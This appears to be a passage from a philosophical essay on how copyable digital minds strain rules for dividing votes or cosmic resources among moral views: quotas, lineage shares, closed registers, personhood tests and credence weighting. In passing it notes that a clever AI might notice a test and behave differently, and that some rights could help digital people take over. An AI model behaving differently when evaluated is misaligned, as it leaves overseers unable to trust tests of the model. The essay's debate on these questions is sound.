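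The story assumes that he is still evil after ideal reflection and that a compressed copy of him counts as a person. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the AI's builders would need a definition of a person that settles whether such copies qualify before anyone tried making them.

One response is to weight minds by how much distinct experience they have. A 34-year-old has lived about 300,000 hours, so a copy with one hour of its own experience would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Dr Evil's trillion copies would then count as 3.3 million people and get 0.03% of the weight. But this only makes his plan more expensive. With more hardware, he could run each copy for years, or run the copies faster so they accumulate experience sooner. The rule would also give a 60-year-old twice the weight of a 30-year-old.

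Another response is to count minds with the same values as one mind, or to give each additional one a tenth of the weight of the one before, so that their total never exceeds 10/9 of one mind's weight. Either rule stops Dr Evil from gaining much weight by making copies. But it also gives 5.5 billion religious people about as much weight as one person with a unique creed, so it no longer divides resources by number of adherents.

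Copying can also distort a count when nobody means to cheat. A scientist might split himself into a trillion branches, each testing one hypothesis, and merge them again when one finds the answer. If the count took place while he was split, his moral view would get 99% of future resources.

### Votes for emulated people

The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of "ems", human minds that run as software and can be copied whenever there is work for them. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started the online discussion *Ideas wanted* by asking which features of democracy could or should survive in such a world.

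One participant suggested giving a copy the vote only after a moderate time, once it had diverged from its original. Parents already face a similar delay, since a child they teach their values to can't vote for 18 years. The delay would at least stop people from copying themselves before an election and merging afterwards. Others replied that people could design copies not to diverge, and that copies who stayed loyal to their family would outcompete the rest. A rule requiring copies to differ by a certain percentage would be easy to cheat. If the government instead specified how copies must differ so that they voted differently, it might as well set the policy itself without a vote.

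Another participant proposed replacing elected leaders with a composite mind. Every citizen would contribute memories, such as losing a child or living in poverty, and the builders would remove duplicates. Someone who copied himself a million times would gain no extra influence, because he would still have only one set of memories. A composite mind might be a well-informed judge of how to divide the galaxies, but it would be a single decision-maker, and whoever edited the memories would have great influence over its opinions.

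Bostrom and Shulman write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. The same choice applies to dividing resources by number of adherents.

### Four ways to limit the weight of copies

The table shows how four possible rules treat two difficult cases: a copy that comes to disagree with its original, and a new mind that is not a copy of anybody.

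| Rule | Copy that comes to disagree | New mind that copies nobody |
|---|---|---|
| People who copy themselves divide their weight with their copies | Takes its fraction to its new view | Has no original to divide with |
| The law sets quotas on creating minds | Directs a full share | Directs a full share, within the quota |
| Each lineage (an original and all its descendants) has one share | Depends on how the lineage decides | Founds a lineage with a full share |
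| The register closes on a fixed date | Directs nothing | Directs nothing |

Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by paying for "voting-clones". One possible change is for creators to share their voting power with their copies. In the four-view example, each total utilitarian and each of her 48 copies would then have 1/49 of a share, and total utilitarianism would stay at 2%. In the per-person version, every copy would still control about 4 billion stars. If 10 of the 49 became religious, 10/49 of the original's share would move to the religious view. A participant in *Ideas wanted* observed that the balance between views would change only when somebody changed their mind.

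The rule of dividing a person's weight among their copies would have to cover everyone who makes a mind of any kind, including minds that copy nobody. Otherwise, a company could alter a copy slightly and register it as a new design. If all makers had to divide their own weight, the total would stay fixed however many minds existed. The rule would then apply to human parents too, and the participant who proposed dividing weight wanted it to cover copies "electronic or flesh". Groups would gain nothing from a high birth rate, but in a family of two parents and eight children, each member would have a fifth of a share, compared with two thirds in a family of two parents and one child.

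A milder version gives a newly designed mind a full share only if making it is as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a child. Few people would then create minds to gain resources for their moral view, because each one would take about eighteen years and a lot of money, and might end up disagreeing with them.

**Quotas.** Shulman and Bostrom compare digital reproduction to a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect that any society with such machines would limit births, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to post a bond to cover the children's needs. The main advantage of a quota is that every permitted mind counts as a full member. The shares depend on who gets the permits. If each view gets them in proportion to its adherents, the shares don't change. If each of the four views may instead create 100 million minds a year, total utilitarianism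 rises from 2% to 8.6% in ten years, and the religious view falls from 55% to 46%.

Quotas also need enforcement inside private computers. A participant in *Ideas wanted* predicted that licensing would lead either to a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or to an illegal underworld that the government brutally repressed. Someone else proposed that an illegal copy should take over its creator's property and rights. That would strongly deter illegal copying, but a creator who made 100 copies would leave each with 1/100 of what he had, and one who cared only about his cause might not mind.

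Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances may have collective rights and responsibilities, much as we hold a person responsible for what she did years ago. A lineage of such instances could likewise direct a single share. If its members decide by majority, a copy that changes its mind and is outvoted gets nothing. If they divide the share equally, members can gain influence by copying themselves. Suppose an original and her single copy disagree, and the copy makes 98 more copies of itself. Equal division gives the copy's side 99% of the lineage's share. Under the rule that makers divide their own weight with their copies, each side keeps half.

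It is also hard to say where a lineage ends. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* argues that being the "same person" would be a matter of degree for AI persons who can duplicate themselves and restore backups. A mind built from parts of a thousand others would belong slightly to each of a thousand lineages. Dividing weight avoids this difficulty as long as the officials know who made whom, because nobody has to decide whether two minds are the same person.

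**A closed register.** The register could close before copying becomes possible, which would exclude copies as well as children born later. Even a copy that had lived its own life for a thousand years would then have no share. Dividing weight is a more lenient version of the closed register, since it fixes the same total but lets latecomers inherit part of it.

### Equal status and unequal shares

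Three of these rules treat a copy differently from an otherwise identical person who was on the register from the start. They may seem to violate Bostrom and Shulman's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which gives equal moral status to minds that have the same functions and the same conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence.

The authors deny that equal status always requires equal treatment. They give the examples of parents, who have special duties to their own children, and doctors, who give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because she will benefit more. They also describe an exception that bears directly on counting adherents: copies that result from illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different origin do not, to reduce the incentive to create them and lessen the consequences.

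The exception is harsh on the copies, who broke no law. Societies used to disinherit illegitimate children partly to discourage their parents, and few people now think that was fair. But Dr Evil's copies would take 99% of everybody else's inheritance, a threat illegitimate children never posed. This justifies limiting the copies' combined weight, but not reducing it to zero. Dividing their creator's share among them removes his incentive just as well.

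Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any rule that divides weight among copies by asking whether we would accept it for humans in similar circumstances. The reason for such a rule is that someone could manufacture supporters, not that the copies are alike. Identical twins can each have a full vote because parents can't produce a million twins or choose their politics. If people could mass-produce loyal adults, we would need the same rule for humans.

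Excluding all digital minds would be much harder to defend. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) requires that only "real, natural persons" take part in online voting, with one vote each. This is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one party takes part under many false identities. The paper also requires that nobody can buy more voting power, as someone could by paying to copy a digital mind. Limiting votes to natural persons is a sensible rule against bots that have no interests of their own. If the rule also kept out a conscious emulation of a human being, its supporters would need a reason other than what the emulation is made of.

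*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the substrate principle covers only minds with the same conscious experience, so it protects less than its name suggests. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests. Officials who wanted to keep copies off the register might favor that theory of consciousness because it would justify excluding them.

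Zack Davis thinks Bostrom and Shulman underestimate how much changes when people design minds. In *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, he objects to their claim that rights such as freedom of speech need "adaptation" for AI systems. He imagines a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters online, and the systems keep posting after the candidate loses. Davis says the main problem is that the systems' makers chose what they want, and that asking whether they have a right to free speech misses this. Being unable to post might feel to them as suffocation feels to us.

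His objection applies even more strongly to a share of the future. If a maker has selected a mind's values to match his own, giving that mind a share gives him a second one. Davis makes a similar point about paying AI systems for their help, since a system perfectly aligned with its users would spend the money only on their aims. In the discussion that followed, one of the authors explained that the propositions were the outline of an abandoned book. He agreed that analogies with existing rights probably work poorly here, but thought that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

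### Welfare without a share for one's values

Perhaps copies could have a claim to decent treatment without any claim to decide how galaxies are used. Young children and animals are already in roughly this position, and many people seem likely to support it for copies. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which experts forecast public opinion after digital minds are created. Among the 50 experts who answered these questions, the median forecasts were that half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30% would favour wider civil rights. The experts disagreed a good deal, and the survey did not ask them what would be right.

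*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for rights that mainly protect digital people from interference, such as rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It warns that some other rights could make it easier for digital people to take over by giving them more legitimate power. *personhood for digital minds is good* also supports legal personhood but expresses uncertainty about the vote, because no tools yet exist to stop Sybil attacks by copied minds.

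The objection is that a mind like ours would want political influence as well as good treatment. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI with the psychology of an ordinary adult. She can't influence the laws and economic rules she lives under, and her makers won't let her form or express political opinions because she might annoy their customers. They look after her wellbeing when doing so is profitable. If Emma has the same interest in political participation as a human adult, kind treatment alone would not satisfy it.

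Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, offer a way to tell which minds have this further claim. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is someone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good. They argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so a machine that could not suffer might still be a person with its own claims. They also argue that if a machine were a person, treating it merely as something that can suffer would wrong it. They don't think any current AI system is a person.

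This distinction suits the headcount rule, because a claim to direct resources according to one's values seems to presuppose the ability to form and revise them. It also excludes the crudest kinds of copying. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a system lasting only a few minutes might have feelings, but that it is much less clear whether it could be a person, since a person exercises these capacities over a lifetime. That counts against treating Dr Evil's compressed copies as persons. A mind built to be unable to give up total utilitarianism would arguably lack the capacity to revise its values. Developers can test AI systems in ways that nobody could test people, for instance by running them through many situations, although a clever system may notice the test and behave differently.

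A patient copier would respond by making minds that can change their views but rarely do, like many human believers. These copies would pass any test that is fair to those believers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject identical treatment for artificial persons, partly because their identity and survival work so differently from ours. One way to treat them differently could be to divide a person's weight among that person and their copies, so each of Emma's copies would have a say but Emma's own would shrink.

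Officials will often not know whether a system is a person. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel imagines systems that are 15% likely to be conscious and deserve rights. He notes that treating them as full equals would mean offering them a path to citizenship and the vote, though they are most probably ordinary artefacts. He also considers an alternative, which is to weight rights by our credence that a system deserves them. If each of the 9.6 billion copies counted as 0.15 of a person, total utilitarianism's share would rise from 2% to 14% instead of 50%. But 64 billion copies would still raise it to half, so the weighting would delay a determined copier but not prevent them from reaching that share.

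Claims to welfare also grow with the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom worry that if digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income, payments might have to fall below what a human needs to survive. *Questions about and Objections* replies that support need not be equal to be fair, since disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others don't. Unequal payments would keep human incomes from being set by the needs of minds that cost less to support, but they would not limit the total cost. If the makers of digital minds had to pay for them out of their own shares, other people would lose nothing. The total utilitarians, for example, could support an enormous number of copies in comfort with their 400 million galaxies.

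### Copies under the credence rule

Copying does not change how probable a moral view is. If total utilitarians made 9.6 billion copies of themselves, the decision-maker would still have 50% credence in their view and 5% in the traditional religious view, so dividing resources by credence would give each view the same share as before. Even if she treated a view's popularity as evidence for it, the copies should not raise her credence. Condorcet's argument for trusting majorities assumes that voters judge independently, whereas the copies agree because they started out identical.

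The copies may still receive a lot of resources, because some of the views with shares hold that welfare matters. The trustees of total utilitarianism would probably fill many of their 10 billion galaxies with whichever minds turn resources into happiness most efficiently, and those might well be copies. Total utilitarianism would have implied this before any copies existed, so a group that copies itself in advance doesn't increase its view's share.

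A view that cares only about people who already exist is easier to exploit. Suppose the trustees of the common-sense welfare view accept that the 9.6 billion copies are people and divide the view's 25% equally among everyone alive. The copies are 49% of the new population, so they would get about 12% of all resources, or 2.4 billion galaxies. Their share would go toward their comfort, not their values, but everyone else would get about half of what they expected. The trustees could exclude copies made to exploit the view, but then they would need their own register of who is eligible.

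The credence rule no longer protects against copying if it averages everyone's credences. In the earlier illustration, each person had 80% credence in her own view, and the average credence in total utilitarianism was 8%. Adding the 9.6 billion copies raises that average to 43%. Choosing the decision-maker by lot from everyone on the register is just as vulnerable, since Dr Evil's trillion copies would give him a 99% chance of being picked.
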